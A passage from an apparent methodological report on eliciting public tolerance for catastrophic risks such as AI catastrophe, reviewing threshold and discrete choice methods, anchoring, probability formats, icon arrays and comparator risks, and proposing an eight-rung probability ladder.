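Alternatively, the surveyor can supply the probability and ask the respondent to accept or reject it. In the simplest version, each person answers yes or no to one randomly chosen risk. *Valuing a Reduction in the Risk of Chronic Kidney Disease* used this design with prices. Fewer people agreed to pay as the price rose, and at the same price more agreed when the reduction in risk was larger. In a tolerance survey, the surveyor would vary the risk of catastrophe and plot the share of respondents who accept each level.

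If each respondent sees only one offer, no earlier offer can distort the answer, and the decision resembles a vote. But one yes or no reveals very little about the person who gave it. Estimating the acceptance rate to within about five percentage points requires about 385 people at each level of risk, or about 3,100 for eight levels. Even then, the survey shows only how acceptance changes with risk across the population, not each person's threshold.

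The threshold technique gets more information from each respondent. Health researchers have used it since the early 1990s to find a patient's maximum acceptable risk, the medical counterpart of a catastrophe tolerance. *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy, describes the technique as a choice between two treatments, one of which works better but carries extra risk. The researcher changes that risk until the respondent switches treatments.

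Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment*, gave this task to 982 British adults, using the same arthritis scenario. The first offer carried a 5% risk of mild side effects, a 2% risk of serious infection and a 0.02% risk of serious side effects. Up to two further offers raised or lowered one of these risks, depending on the previous answer, while the other two stayed the same. The series then began again for the next risk. People who accepted the highest risk offered typed the most they would accept, and those who rejected the lowest said whether they would accept any risk at all. Every threshold survey needs follow-ups like these, because otherwise the highest and lowest risks offered limit the range of thresholds it can measure.

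The same people also completed a discrete choice experiment, in which respondents choose repeatedly between whole packages of features. Here they saw 15 sets of two treatments and a no-treatment option. The treatments differed in effectiveness, in how and how often people took them, and in all three risks. Nobody states a threshold in such an experiment. Instead, a statistical model works out how much each feature contributes to people's choices, and the researcher calculates how much risk would cancel out the benefit:

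$$\text{maximum acceptable risk} = \frac{\text{value of the benefit}}{\text{cost of one percentage point of risk}}$$

In this study, each percentage-point reduction in the chance of arthritis added about 0.05 on the model's scale, and each percentage point of infection risk subtracted about 0.14. A 40-point reduction in the chance of arthritis therefore added 2.0, enough to offset an infection risk of roughly 14%.

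The two methods gave roughly similar maximum acceptable risks for the serious harms. The discrete choice experiment gave 14.0% for infection and 1.2% for serious side effects, and the threshold technique gave 10.2% and 1.4%. For mild side effects, the discrete choice experiment gave 50.8% and the threshold technique only 18.1%. Veldwijk and colleagues suspected that the threshold technique's first offer of 5% had lowered respondents' answers. Extrapolation explains the gap at least as well, because no treatment in the discrete choice experiment had more than a 10% risk of mild side effects, and the 50.8% figure comes from extending a straight line to about five times that risk.

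The threshold series also seems to have stopped too low. For each of the three harms, the largest group of respondents (43% to 53%) had thresholds in a band that began at the top of the range. They had evidently accepted every offer and then typed a number, which the technique is meant to avoid.

The two tasks can also produce similar averages but different results for the same person. Sutphin and colleagues gave both tasks to 249 people and got nearly identical averages, 13.0% from the discrete choice experiment and 13.8% from the threshold technique, but for 48% of respondents the two results differed by more than two percentage points. A regulator who needs only an average might use either method, but neither is a reliable measure of what a particular person would accept.

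Discrete choice experiments are most useful for studying how tolerance changes with the benefit, the severity or the period, because they can vary all three at once. Despite the added complexity, 72% of Veldwijk and colleagues' sample found the choices between packages easy to understand, compared with 65% for the threshold task. But the method needs larger samples, and its thresholds depend on the shape of the model. For catastrophe risks that span seven orders of magnitude, a straight line through a few tested levels would give very poor estimates.

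Thresholds for separate risks can't be added either. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that each maximum applies only if the other risks stay fixed. Someone who would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic, or the same chance of an AI system escaping control, may well refuse both together. To get a single threshold for all AI catastrophes, it is simpler to define the event broadly and use the threshold technique.

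### How the first offer and the range affect answers

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even an uninformative one. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, suggest that an anchor makes people think of the features it shares with the thing they are judging. A first offer of 1 in 10 would then bring to mind reasons why cancer cures might justify a large risk, while one of 1 in 100 million would bring to mind reasons why only a minute risk could be acceptable. Respondents may also treat the first offer as a hint about what experts consider normal.

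*Influenced from the start* measured the effect of the starting point in time trade-off, a task in which people decide how many years of life they would give up to avoid poor health. The answers are converted into values for health states, where 1 is full health and 0 is dead. Moving the starting point from the lowest to the highest position raised the values by 0.19 on average. People who started low were also more likely to rate the worst state above the best one, so the low starting point may also have made the task harder.

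Studies of the threshold technique have found mixed evidence on whether the starting point affects answers. Percy and Llewellyn-Thomas asked people to choose between an order not to resuscitate them and resuscitation that might leave them brain-dead. People whose offers started at certain recovery and got worse gave up on resuscitation while the odds were still fairly good, whereas those whose offers started at certain brain death and improved accepted worse odds. Four other studies, on treatments for cancer and arthritis, varied the starting point and found no significant effect. Perhaps the starting point matters less when people know the treatments and have firmer views about them. If so, researchers should expect the larger effect in surveys about AI catastrophes, because no respondent has experience of the decision.

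Ranges can anchor people too. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments in which a range, such as a price between $800 and $1,200, influenced judgements, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a single price. People also avoid the ends of a scale. In one experiment, people adjusting an estimate were less likely to move it by at least 6 units when the limit was 6 than when it was 15. Respondents who would accept a 1% risk may avoid that answer if the options run from 1% to 50%, because it looks extremely low. If the options run from 1 in a million to 1%, the same answer looks extremely high.

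*Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how the public values health gains at different ages, describes random starting points as a common way to test for starting-point bias and address it. The study starts everyone from equal numbers of patients because equal treatment is the existing policy. AI catastrophe has no comparable default, so a fixed start would be arbitrary. Randomising shows how much the first offer influences answers and stops one arbitrary number from shifting the whole sample, though each respondent may still be influenced by the offer they see.

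### A procedure with eight rungs

The following version of the threshold technique covers the range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million. It has eight rungs, each ten times smaller than the last, and respondents see one offer at a time, so they never see the whole range. The first offer is 1 in 10,000. Anyone who accepts it should accept every smaller risk, so the computer drops those and offers the middle of the larger ones. Anyone who rejects it moves to the smaller ones in the same way. Each answer removes about half of what remains:

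| Answers, in order | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| Yes to 1 in 10,000; yes to 1 in 100; yes to 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 or more |
| Yes to 1 in 10,000; yes to 1 in 100; no to 1 in 10 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| Yes to 1 in 10,000; no to 1 in 100; yes to 1 in 1,000 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Yes to 1 in 10,000; no to 1 in 100; no to 1 in 1,000 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
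| No to 1 in 10,000; yes to 1 in 1 million; yes to 1 in 100,000 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| No to 1 in 10,000; yes to 1 in 1 million; no to 1 in 100,000 | Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 |
| No to 1 in 10,000; no to 1 in 1 million; yes to 1 in 10 million | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million |
| No to 1 in 10,000; no to 1 in 1 million; no to 1 in 10 million; yes to 1 in 100 million | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million |
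| No to all four of these | Below 1 in 100 million, or zero |

Respondents need three choices to reach seven of the nine intervals and four to reach the other two. On the GovAI scale, seven of the eight rungs would have fallen inside the lowest option. Later sections cover how to write each probability and how to analyse interval answers.

The weakness of halving is that it never returns to an offer. Suppose a respondent would accept up to 1 in 20 but misreads the first offer and rejects it. The computer then offers only smaller risks. The respondent correctly accepts 1 in a million, then 1 in 100,000, so the computer places their limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. That is at least 500 times too low, and the answers are identical to those of someone whose limit really is in that range. A mistake at the last choice is much less serious because it moves the person only to the neighbouring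 interval.

However, if a respondent makes a single mistake, the offer they got wrong forms one edge of the final interval. After wrongly rejecting an offer, a respondent accepts everything below it, so the search ends just below the rejected offer. After a wrong acceptance, the search ends just above the accepted offer. The surveyor can therefore catch a mistake made at any step by repeating the offers at both edges, and nobody has to make more than six choices. If there is time for only one repeat, it should be the first offer, where a mistake can cause the largest error.

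If people slip on one answer in 20, and their slips are independent, 95% of those who got the first offer wrong will contradict themselves when they see it again. But so will 5% of those who got it right, so a contradiction doesn't reveal which answer was the mistake. After a contradiction, the surveyor should therefore ask a third time, go with the majority, and resume the search on the other side of the offer if the first answer was in the minority. This reduces the error rate at that offer from 5% to about 0.7%. Repeating the question won't help with someone who misreads 1 in 10,000 the same way every time, and someone whose tolerance is close to 1 in 10,000 may waver without making any mistake.

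*Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, a survey about how to share out health gains, paused when a respondent made an unexpected choice at the first step so that they could reconsider or leave. This works when one option is clearly better, such as ten extra years of life for 100 people instead of one extra year. But rejecting a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe isn't clearly a mistake, and pausing after every rejection would pressure people to accept the risk.

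The first offer can come from anywhere on the ladder. Even if it is 1 in 10, a rejection leaves eight of the nine intervals, which three more choices can separate. A surveyor can therefore start half the sample at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in a million, and still need only four choices. If the groups then differ in the share whose thresholds are at least 1 in 100,000, the starting point has affected the answers. Some of that difference may come from mistakes, because people who answer the first offer wrongly end up with a threshold next to it. Only the difference that remains after the repeats have removed these mistakes is likely to be anchoring.

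### Choices or typed numbers

For respondents with low numeracy, accepting or rejecting an offer is probably better than typing a number. They don't have to know that 1 in 10,000 is 0.01%, or decide how many zeros to enter, and they can't fall back on "fifty-fifty". *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* similarly used successive choices because respondents found it hard to state directly how many patients would make two programmes equally good.

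The support for this is indirect. The Dutch experiment compared typed numbers with a visual line, not with offers, and it concerned likelihood. Choices also don't remove the influence of numeracy. In Veldwijk and colleagues' threshold task, people with low numeracy accepted a risk of mild side effects about 8 percentage points lower than people with high numeracy did. The low-numeracy group may have understood the offers less well or been more cautious.

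The eight-rung ladder is less precise than a typed answer, because it puts 2 in 10,000 and 8 in 10,000 in the same interval. One further offer, at about 3 in 10,000, would split that interval into two that each span a factor of roughly three. This is probably as fine as the question allows, since a respondent who hesitates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 has no more precise figure to report. Starting-point bias is a more serious problem. An open box has no first offer, so a survey with enough respondents could check for this bias by giving a random minority the box instead of the ladder and comparing the medians.

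## Showing small probabilities as percentages, frequencies and pictures

The ladder's offers all have the form "1 in 10,000". A surveyor could also write 0.01% or 10 in 100,000, or colour one dot in a grid of 10,000. These all show the same probability, but people rate some versions as larger than others, so the format can change respondents' thresholds even when their values stay the same. Guides to risk communication often recommend expressing the probability as a count out of a reference group, which is called a frequency format. Much of the evidence for this format comes from a harder task than judging one small risk.

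### Where frequencies help

In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems that required combining several probabilities, such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. The students solved roughly half of the problems when the numbers were counts and well under a third when they were percentages.

The mammogram figures that Colomé and colleagues gave their students show why. In percentages, 4% of women over 50 have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 75% of them and for 12.5% of the others. The chance of cancer after a positive result is therefore

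$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.75}{0.04 \times 0.75 + 0.96 \times 0.125} = 0.2$$

Expressed as counts, 4 of 100 women have cancer. Three of those 4 test positive, and so do 12 of the 96 women without cancer. Of the 15 women who test positive, 3 (20%) have cancer. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. The group sizes already reflect how common the disease is, so the reader only has to add and divide.

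Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies and found that natural frequencies improved understanding of diagnostic and screening tests (cited in Fallon, Bargary and colleagues, 2024, *Words and numbers*). This advantage disappears in a tolerance question, which gives respondents a single probability and nothing to combine it with. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, treats simple frequencies and simple percentages as equally suitable for showing the chance of a single event.

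Percentages have done better than frequencies in some large studies. In 2011, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz showed nearly 3,000 US adults tables of the benefits and harms of drugs. People understood percentages slightly better than counts out of 1,000, and did worst with counts whose denominator varied. For *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), Freeman, Kerr and colleagues surveyed 5,520 British adults about ways to present a person's risk of dying if they caught the virus. In one experiment, people rated "12%" as easier to understand than "120 out of 1,000" (5.81 against 5.46 on a 7-point scale).

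Those ratings show only how well people thought they had understood. In a later experiment, Freeman and colleagues showed people a realistic mock-up of a test result and asked them to report the risk both as a percentage and as a count out of 10,000. The odds of reporting the percentage correctly were more than three times as high for a risk of 2% or 20% as for one of 0.01%. Accuracy on the count showed no such overall drop for small risks. Percentages therefore seem to work well until they need several decimal places, and most of the risks on the ladder are small enough to need them.

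### Formats that make the same risk feel larger

Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor showed in 2000 that the format can change experts' decisions. They asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. 41% refused to discharge the patient when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, compared with 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. In follow-up work, people were more likely to picture a violent patient when they read the frequencies. A student surveyed by Fallon and colleagues gave a similar reason for preferring frequencies: "When I hear 10 people I think of close friends and family".

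The COVID-19 surveys found an effect in the same direction among the general public. Freeman and colleagues showed people five risks between 0.1% and 20% in one of four formats. Respondents rated each risk on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", recorded as 0 to 100. For the four risks of 1% and above, average ratings were about 10 points higher for "x in 100" than for percentages, about 13 points higher for "x in 1,000", and about 30 points higher for "1 in x". A separate group who rated percentages on an 11-point scale gave similar answers, except at 20%. This suggests that ratings of percentages were not low simply because people matched the slider to the number, moving it 12% of the way along for a 12% risk. The format mattered least at 0.1%, the smallest risk tested, so the gap could be smaller still at 1 in 10,000.

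If a format makes risks feel larger, respondents should reject offers sooner, which lowers their thresholds. They should also type smaller numbers, because each unit feels larger and a smaller number conveys the same level of risk. Freeman and colleagues found this when they described five people and asked respondents to estimate each one's chance of dying. Average estimates were highest when respondents typed a percentage, lower when they typed a number out of 100, and lowest when they typed a number out of 1,000. These were likelihood estimates, but if tolerance works the same way, a survey in percentages will make the public look more willing to take risks, whether respondents type a threshold or judge offers.

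People tend to rate a risk as higher when it is written as "1 in x" than as an equivalent ratio with a larger numerator. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked 63 patients on an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Those told that the risk of malaria was 1 in 200 rated it at 3.8 out of 7, while those told it was 5 in 1,000 rated it at 3.1. The first group was also more worried (5.2 against 4.2). The effect seems to depend on the numerator being 1 and not on the size of the denominator, because people rated 3 in 48 about the same as 10 in 160, and 2 in 5 about the same as 40 in 100.

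*Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five replications, three of which found no significant difference. Pooling them with the original experiments gave an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations across 11 comparisons and 1,131 people. The effect is therefore probably real but moderate, and a small survey could easily miss it. It was no stronger among people with low numeracy, so a surveyor can't remove it by excluding them. Pighin and colleagues found no difference among 56 doctors, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one among patients.

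It is hard to say which format gives people the right impression of the risk. Pighin and colleagues noted that "1 in 200" might make people overestimate the risk or "5 in 1,000" might make them underestimate it. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018) later concluded in *"1-in-X" bias* that "1 in X" causes overestimation. The cause of this bias is also uncertain. In *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, Savadori and Pighin (2025) found that people could picture a 1-in-X ratio more easily than an equivalent ratio with larger numbers, but asking people to imagine the group didn't remove the bias.

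Older research seems to suggest the opposite. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cause of death that killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. Psychologists call this denominator neglect, since people seem to look at the number of deaths and overlook the size of the group. In a related finding, called ratio bias, people prefer a lottery with 10 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10. If people always neglected denominators, 5 in 1,000 should feel larger than 1 in 200, but Pighin and colleagues found the opposite.

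The two sets of results come from different tasks. In most ratio-bias experiments, people compared two ratios side by side, whereas the maternity patients saw only one. Yamagishi's participants also rated one ratio at a time, but Pighin and colleagues point out that these participants were told the denominator only at the start of each session, not with each cause of death. Some may have forgotten it. The ladder involves both tasks, because respondents see the first offer alone and can compare every later one with it. Offers of "1 in 10,000" and then "1 in 1 million" differ only in the denominator, so they look the same to a respondent who overlooks denominators. Using a fixed denominator would put the difference in the numerator instead.

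A surveyor could also state the chance that no catastrophe happens, such as 99.99%. In the COVID-19 mock-ups, people who saw the chance of surviving were less accurate when reporting the count out of 10,000. They also judged death less likely than did people who read a text version about deaths. A tolerance question should therefore state the chance of the catastrophe itself.

### Icon arrays and animation

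An icon array is a grid of identical symbols in which the coloured ones represent the people affected. Pighin and colleagues tested whether showing the numerator and denominator together in this way would help. They told 192 adults that a pregnant woman's risk of having a child with Down syndrome was either "1 in 10" or "10 in 100". Without an icon array, people rated the risk at 7.4 out of 11 for "1 in 10" and 5.6 for "10 in 100". With one, the ratings were 5.9 and 6.0, both close to the rating for "10 in 100" without a picture. If the picture gave people the more accurate impression, this suggests that people who saw only "1 in 10" overestimated the risk.

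Colomé and colleagues gave half their students icon arrays and the other half written frequencies. Students who saw icons found the breast cancer statistics easier to understand (3.0 against 4.1 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 8). They also distinguished better between the two diseases when judging how likely each was after a positive mammogram or a salty diet. But the format hardly affected students' recommendations. The icons were human figures, and among students who saw them, those with low numeracy were more worried by breast cancer than the others. With written frequencies, the two groups worried equally. Pictures of people may therefore add emotion for some respondents.

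*Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether animation is a good way to show that chance decides the outcome. In the study, 4,198 US adults chose between two treatments for thyroid cancer. Both treatments worked equally well and caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and the other in 14%. Each participant saw one of ten displays. The control display was a still 10-by-10 grid with the coloured squares grouped together. In other displays, the coloured squares were scattered, appeared one at a time, settled into a group, or shuffled.

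No animation significantly improved any result. Among people with higher numeracy, 85% chose the better treatment when the squares were grouped and still, but only 68% did when they had to press a button to shuffle the squares, probably because the movement stopped them from counting. People with lower numeracy chose correctly about three-quarters of the time whatever the display, but the shuffling made them worse at recognising that the two treatments carried an equal risk of fatigue. The only animation that did no harm was one in which grouped squares appeared one at a time. Even with the still display, only 47% of people with lower numeracy and 65% of those with higher numeracy could say which treatment caused more mouth and throat problems, where the difference was two squares.

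### Dot grids and scales for very small risks

Icon arrays need one symbol for each unit of the denominator. A risk of 1 in 10,000 fits on a laptop screen as a square of 100 by 100 dots, but a risk of 1 in 10 million would fill nearly five full-HD screens even at one dot per pixel, because each screen has about 2 million pixels. A linear scale from 0% to 100% is as coarse as the slider described earlier. On a 20-centimetre line that ends at 1%, 1 in 10,000 is 2 millimetres from zero, but 1 in 10 million is still too close to zero to see. A logarithmic scale can show both risks.

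*Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) provides the best evidence on which of these pictures makes people respond to the size of a small risk. Economists often ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower chance of dying, and use the answers to value safety rules. Someone who would pay $100 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000 should pay nearly $200 to reduce it by 2 in 10,000, because the payment is too small to change how much they need the rest of their money. In practice, people often state about the same amount for both, either because they don't grasp the difference between the two reductions or because they are expressing support for safety in general.

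Corso and colleagues separated these explanations by changing only how they showed the risk. One group saw no visual aid. The others saw a linear scale, a logarithmic scale or an array of 25,000 dots. Within each group, the researchers checked whether people would pay more for a larger reduction, and whether the increase was in proportion:

| Visual aid | Paid more for a larger reduction | Consistent with payment in proportion |
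|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Linear scale | Yes | No |
| Logarithmic scale | Yes | Yes |
| 25,000 dots | Yes | Yes |

The results suggest that many people had values that did depend on the size of the risk but couldn't apply them to a bare number, since a picture shouldn't have helped people who were simply stating their support for safety. This is encouraging for tolerance surveys, where the same failure would look like probability neglect. The evidence for proportional payment is weaker than it sounds, because "consistent with" means only that Corso and colleagues couldn't rule it out, and a noisy comparison makes it harder to rule out. They also asked people to pay for their own safety, and a person may think differently about a risk that a government accepts for everyone.

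Logarithmic scales did less well in the COVID-19 research. In interviews, 21 of 29 people found them confusing or unfair, and one complained that a 12% risk "has been manipulated to look higher". In a survey experiment, however, people rated a 12% risk about the same whether they saw it on a logarithmic or a linear scale. Trust was slightly lower with the logarithmic scale. Freeman and colleagues describe this difference as significant in their discussion, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). They recommended a linear scale that stops at the highest risk anyone is likely to face.

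That recommendation suits their problem, since a linear scale shows 12% clearly. They also meant to include a 0.1% risk, but left it out of the comparison because some participants saw a faulty graphic. Corso and colleagues' result is more relevant for risks far below 1%, and a surveyor should explain in a sentence that each step on the scale is ten times smaller than the last.

### One event that happens to everyone or to no one

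All the frequencies above are counts of people. If an operation's risk of death is 3 in 10,000, about 3 of every 10,000 patients die from it. The risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone can't be counted this way, because the catastrophe can happen only once and would kill all of us if it did.

People can misunderstand one-off probabilities even when the event is familiar. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day, instead of on 30% of the days with such a forecast. The forecast didn't state what the 30% referred to, so people supplied their own reference group. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticises "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for the same omission, and recommends naming the people and the period.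 That works for diabetes but would mislead people in a question about extinction. A respondent who reads "1 in 10,000" beside a grid of human figures may conclude that one person in every 10,000 will die, which would mean 800,000 certain deaths in a world of 8 billion people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction has the same average number of deaths, but most likely nobody dies and otherwise everyone does, so someone could reasonably accept either risk and refuse the other.

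A survey therefore needs something other than people to count:

| What the question counts | Example for 1 in 10,000 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Possible futures | "Imagine 10,000 equally likely ways the next 20 years could go. In one of them, everyone dies." | Respondents may think that people can choose which future happens. |
| Balls in an urn | "Someone draws one ball from an urn that holds 10,000. If it is red, everyone dies." | The odds seem known and nobody seems responsible. |
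| Repeated worlds | "If 10,000 planets like ours built this system, everyone on one of them would die." | The loss seems limited because people survive elsewhere. |

Researchers appear to have tested only the urn, and only for an ordinary medical risk, malaria in travellers. Pighin and colleagues told 81 maternity patients to imagine drawing a ball from an urn with 199 white balls and 1 red one, or with 995 white and 5 red. The patients still rated a risk of 1 in 200 as larger than one of 5 in 1,000 (3.7 against 3.1), so describing the urn didn't remove the 1-in-X effect. Because every patient read about the urn, the experiment can't show whether it weakened the effect. Malaria also strikes some travellers and not others, so the result doesn't tell us whether an urn helps people understand that a catastrophe would happen to everyone at once.

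An urn shows that there is a single draw and that it settles the outcome for everyone. It can also give a sense of scale. A hundred marbles one centimetre across fill less than half a cup, 10,000 fill a bucket, and 10 million fill a delivery van. But an urn has exact odds. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know, and an estimate of AI risk is much more like an urn whose contents they don't know. People might therefore accept a higher risk from an urn than from a real AI system. That is fine if the surveyor wants to measure tolerance for a known probability, but the surveyor has to say so when reporting the results.

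Repeated worlds are the worst of the three because the wording replaces one choice that risks everything with 10,000 choices whose results average out, and people can reasonably treat these differently. Someone may accept losing one planet in 10,000 but refuse a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing their only planet. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1963 of a colleague who refused a single even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would take a hundred such bets.

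Possible futures avoid this if surveyors explain that only one will become real. They also suit a picture better than an urn does, since each dot can represent a whole future. To stop respondents from thinking that good management could avoid the bad futures, surveyors can explain that the estimate already allows for every precaution. They still need to test whether people understand this wording, for example by asking how many people would die if the catastrophe happened. Anyone who answers "one in 10,000" to a question about extinction has misread the offer.

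### Recommended displays

If a survey asks only about risks of 1% or more, percentages are the simplest choice. A ladder that reaches 1 in 100 million needs one format for every rung, because a change from percentages to frequencies partway down would make the smaller risks feel larger than they are. The following wording and pictures suit the AI accident described earlier:

| Chance | Wording | Picture |
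|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | "The accident happens in 1 million out of 100 million possible futures." | Grid of 10,000 dots with 100 coloured and grouped, plus a mark on a logarithmic scale |
| 1 in 10,000 | "The accident happens in 10,000 out of 100 million possible futures." | The same grid with one dot coloured, plus the scale |
| 1 in 10 million | "The accident happens in 10 out of 100 million possible futures." | The scale only |

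The introduction to the ladder should explain that all 100 million futures are equally likely and that only one will happen. Every offer then has the same denominator, so respondents who look only at the numerator still see that the risk has changed. On the eight-rung ladder, the numerator is 1 only at the last rung.

The main weakness of this wording is its large numbers. Yamagishi's results suggest that 10,000 bad futures will sound alarming whatever the total, and most of the experiments above used denominators of 1,000 or less. A surveyor should therefore give a random part of the sample the plain "1 in x" version and compare the thresholds to test format invariance. If the ladder stops at 1 in 10,000, it is better to give a percentage together with a count out of 10,000, as Freeman and colleagues recommend.

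Strong evidence supports using a picture for a risk of 1 in 100. Grouped icons did best in Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues' comparison, and an icon array removed the 1-in-X effect for a risk of 1 in 10. The dots should be plain because they represent futures, not people. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the closest evidence comes from Corso and colleagues, who used an array of 25,000 dots. On a phone, each dot would be only a few pixels wide, so the coloured one needs strong contrast or an arrow.

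At 1 in 10 million, the logarithmic scale is the only option with any supporting evidence, and that evidence doesn't extend to risks this small. Reusing the grid with a note such as "one dot in 1,000 grids like this" would be a mistake, because respondents who skipped the note would see the same picture as for 1 in 10,000. But if the grid is dropped and thresholds cluster at 1 in 10,000, the smallest risk shown with a grid, the change of picture may be the reason.

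The scale also shows respondents a range of probabilities, which they would not see from the ladder alone. It should look the same for every offer and extend beyond both ends of the ladder, for example from certainty to 1 in a billion, so that no offer is at either end of the scale. Marking familiar risks along it would make the steps easier to understand but would also introduce biases.

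## Comparing the risk with familiar ones

A comparator is a familiar risk of known size. A tolerance survey can show one beside a probability to help respondents understand it. Someone judging a 1 in 10,000 chance, for example, might read that it is close to an American's chance of dying in a road crash this year. Respondents can also answer with a comparator instead of a probability. If a respondent says that AI should be as safe as flying, the researcher looks up how safe flying is.

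Comparing a risk with a familiar one can make its probability easier to judge, but it may also change the judgement. Respondents can give an answer such as "as safe as flying" without using numbers, but the researcher must then work out which number they meant.

### How much context people need

Few people can relate "one in a million" to anything in their lives, so the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* recommends comparing unfamiliar risks with familiar ones. A single comparison may not be enough. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether lay people could tell which chemical plants were safer. They told people how likely a serious accident was at a plant and compared this with other risks, such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low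 probabilities. In particular, they thought people need scenarios that have a known place on the probability scale and evoke their own feelings of risk.

A statistic about car deaths has a place on the risk scale, but on its own it evokes little feeling. A surveyor can instead describe a specific situation, such as "driving over an icy mountain pass at night," and give the chance of a fatal crash on such a drive. The description evokes a feeling, and the probability shows respondents where the risk falls on the scale.

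Kunreuther and colleagues explained their results with Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability, which is how easily a person can judge whether a value is good or bad on its own. In a 1996 experiment, Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more, because anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is similarly hard to judge on its own. On the ladder, comparators should therefore help most with the first offer, which respondents see alone.

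Probability neglect also appears in decisions about insurance. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) asked what people would pay to insure against an unlikely loss. Many would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, making it 1,000 times larger had almost no effect on what people would pay. Worry explained their payments much better than their own estimates of the probability did. Any real estimate of AI risk is ambiguous too, so answers to a tolerance survey could be similarly insensitive to the probability.

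A surveyor can test whether comparisons with familiar risks help respondents distinguish small probabilities. Half the sample sees only a probability, and the other half also sees the comparisons. Within each half, some people judge a risk of 1 in 1,000 and others a risk of 1 in a million. If the comparisons help, the share who accept the risk should differ more between the two probabilities in the half that sees them.

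### One sample, two estimates of extinction

The largest known effect of adding comparators comes from questions about how likely extinction is, not about how much risk people would accept. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute also surveyed the public and published the results in its full report on the tournament.

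In the first public survey, 912 college graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2%.

The institute then questioned people from the same sample in a different way. It showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

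The follow-up added examples and replaced percentages with odds, and either change could have lowered the estimates. Odds could have done so because people mostly see "1 in X" used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, while they see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls. Separating the two effects would take four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds. In each pair, one group would see examples of very unlikely events and the other only ordinary ones, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6).

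Both medians look wrong as beliefs about extinction risk. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies a natural extinction risk of roughly 1 in 13,000 between 2022 and 2100. Humans may well be safer than most mammals because we live almost everywhere, but the median of 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than that, and it should also include the risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents who answered 5% may have meant little more than "very unlikely".

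The respondents were more consistent about the relative sizes of the risks. Their median for AI extinction was 40% of their median for all extinction when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. This ratio of medians needn't hold for any one person. The respondents may have believed that extinction is very unlikely and that AI accounts for a good part of the danger, without having a particular number in mind. The same vague belief would then have led them to give different figures in the two formats.

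Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for risk tolerance. People may hold firmer views about what they would accept than about what will happen, or the reverse. But even a shift one-hundredth as large would change a threshold by a factor of 7,500, almost four rungs on the ladder. If a survey shows every respondent the same comparators, researchers can't tell how much the comparators affected the result.

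### What Australians meant by aviation safety

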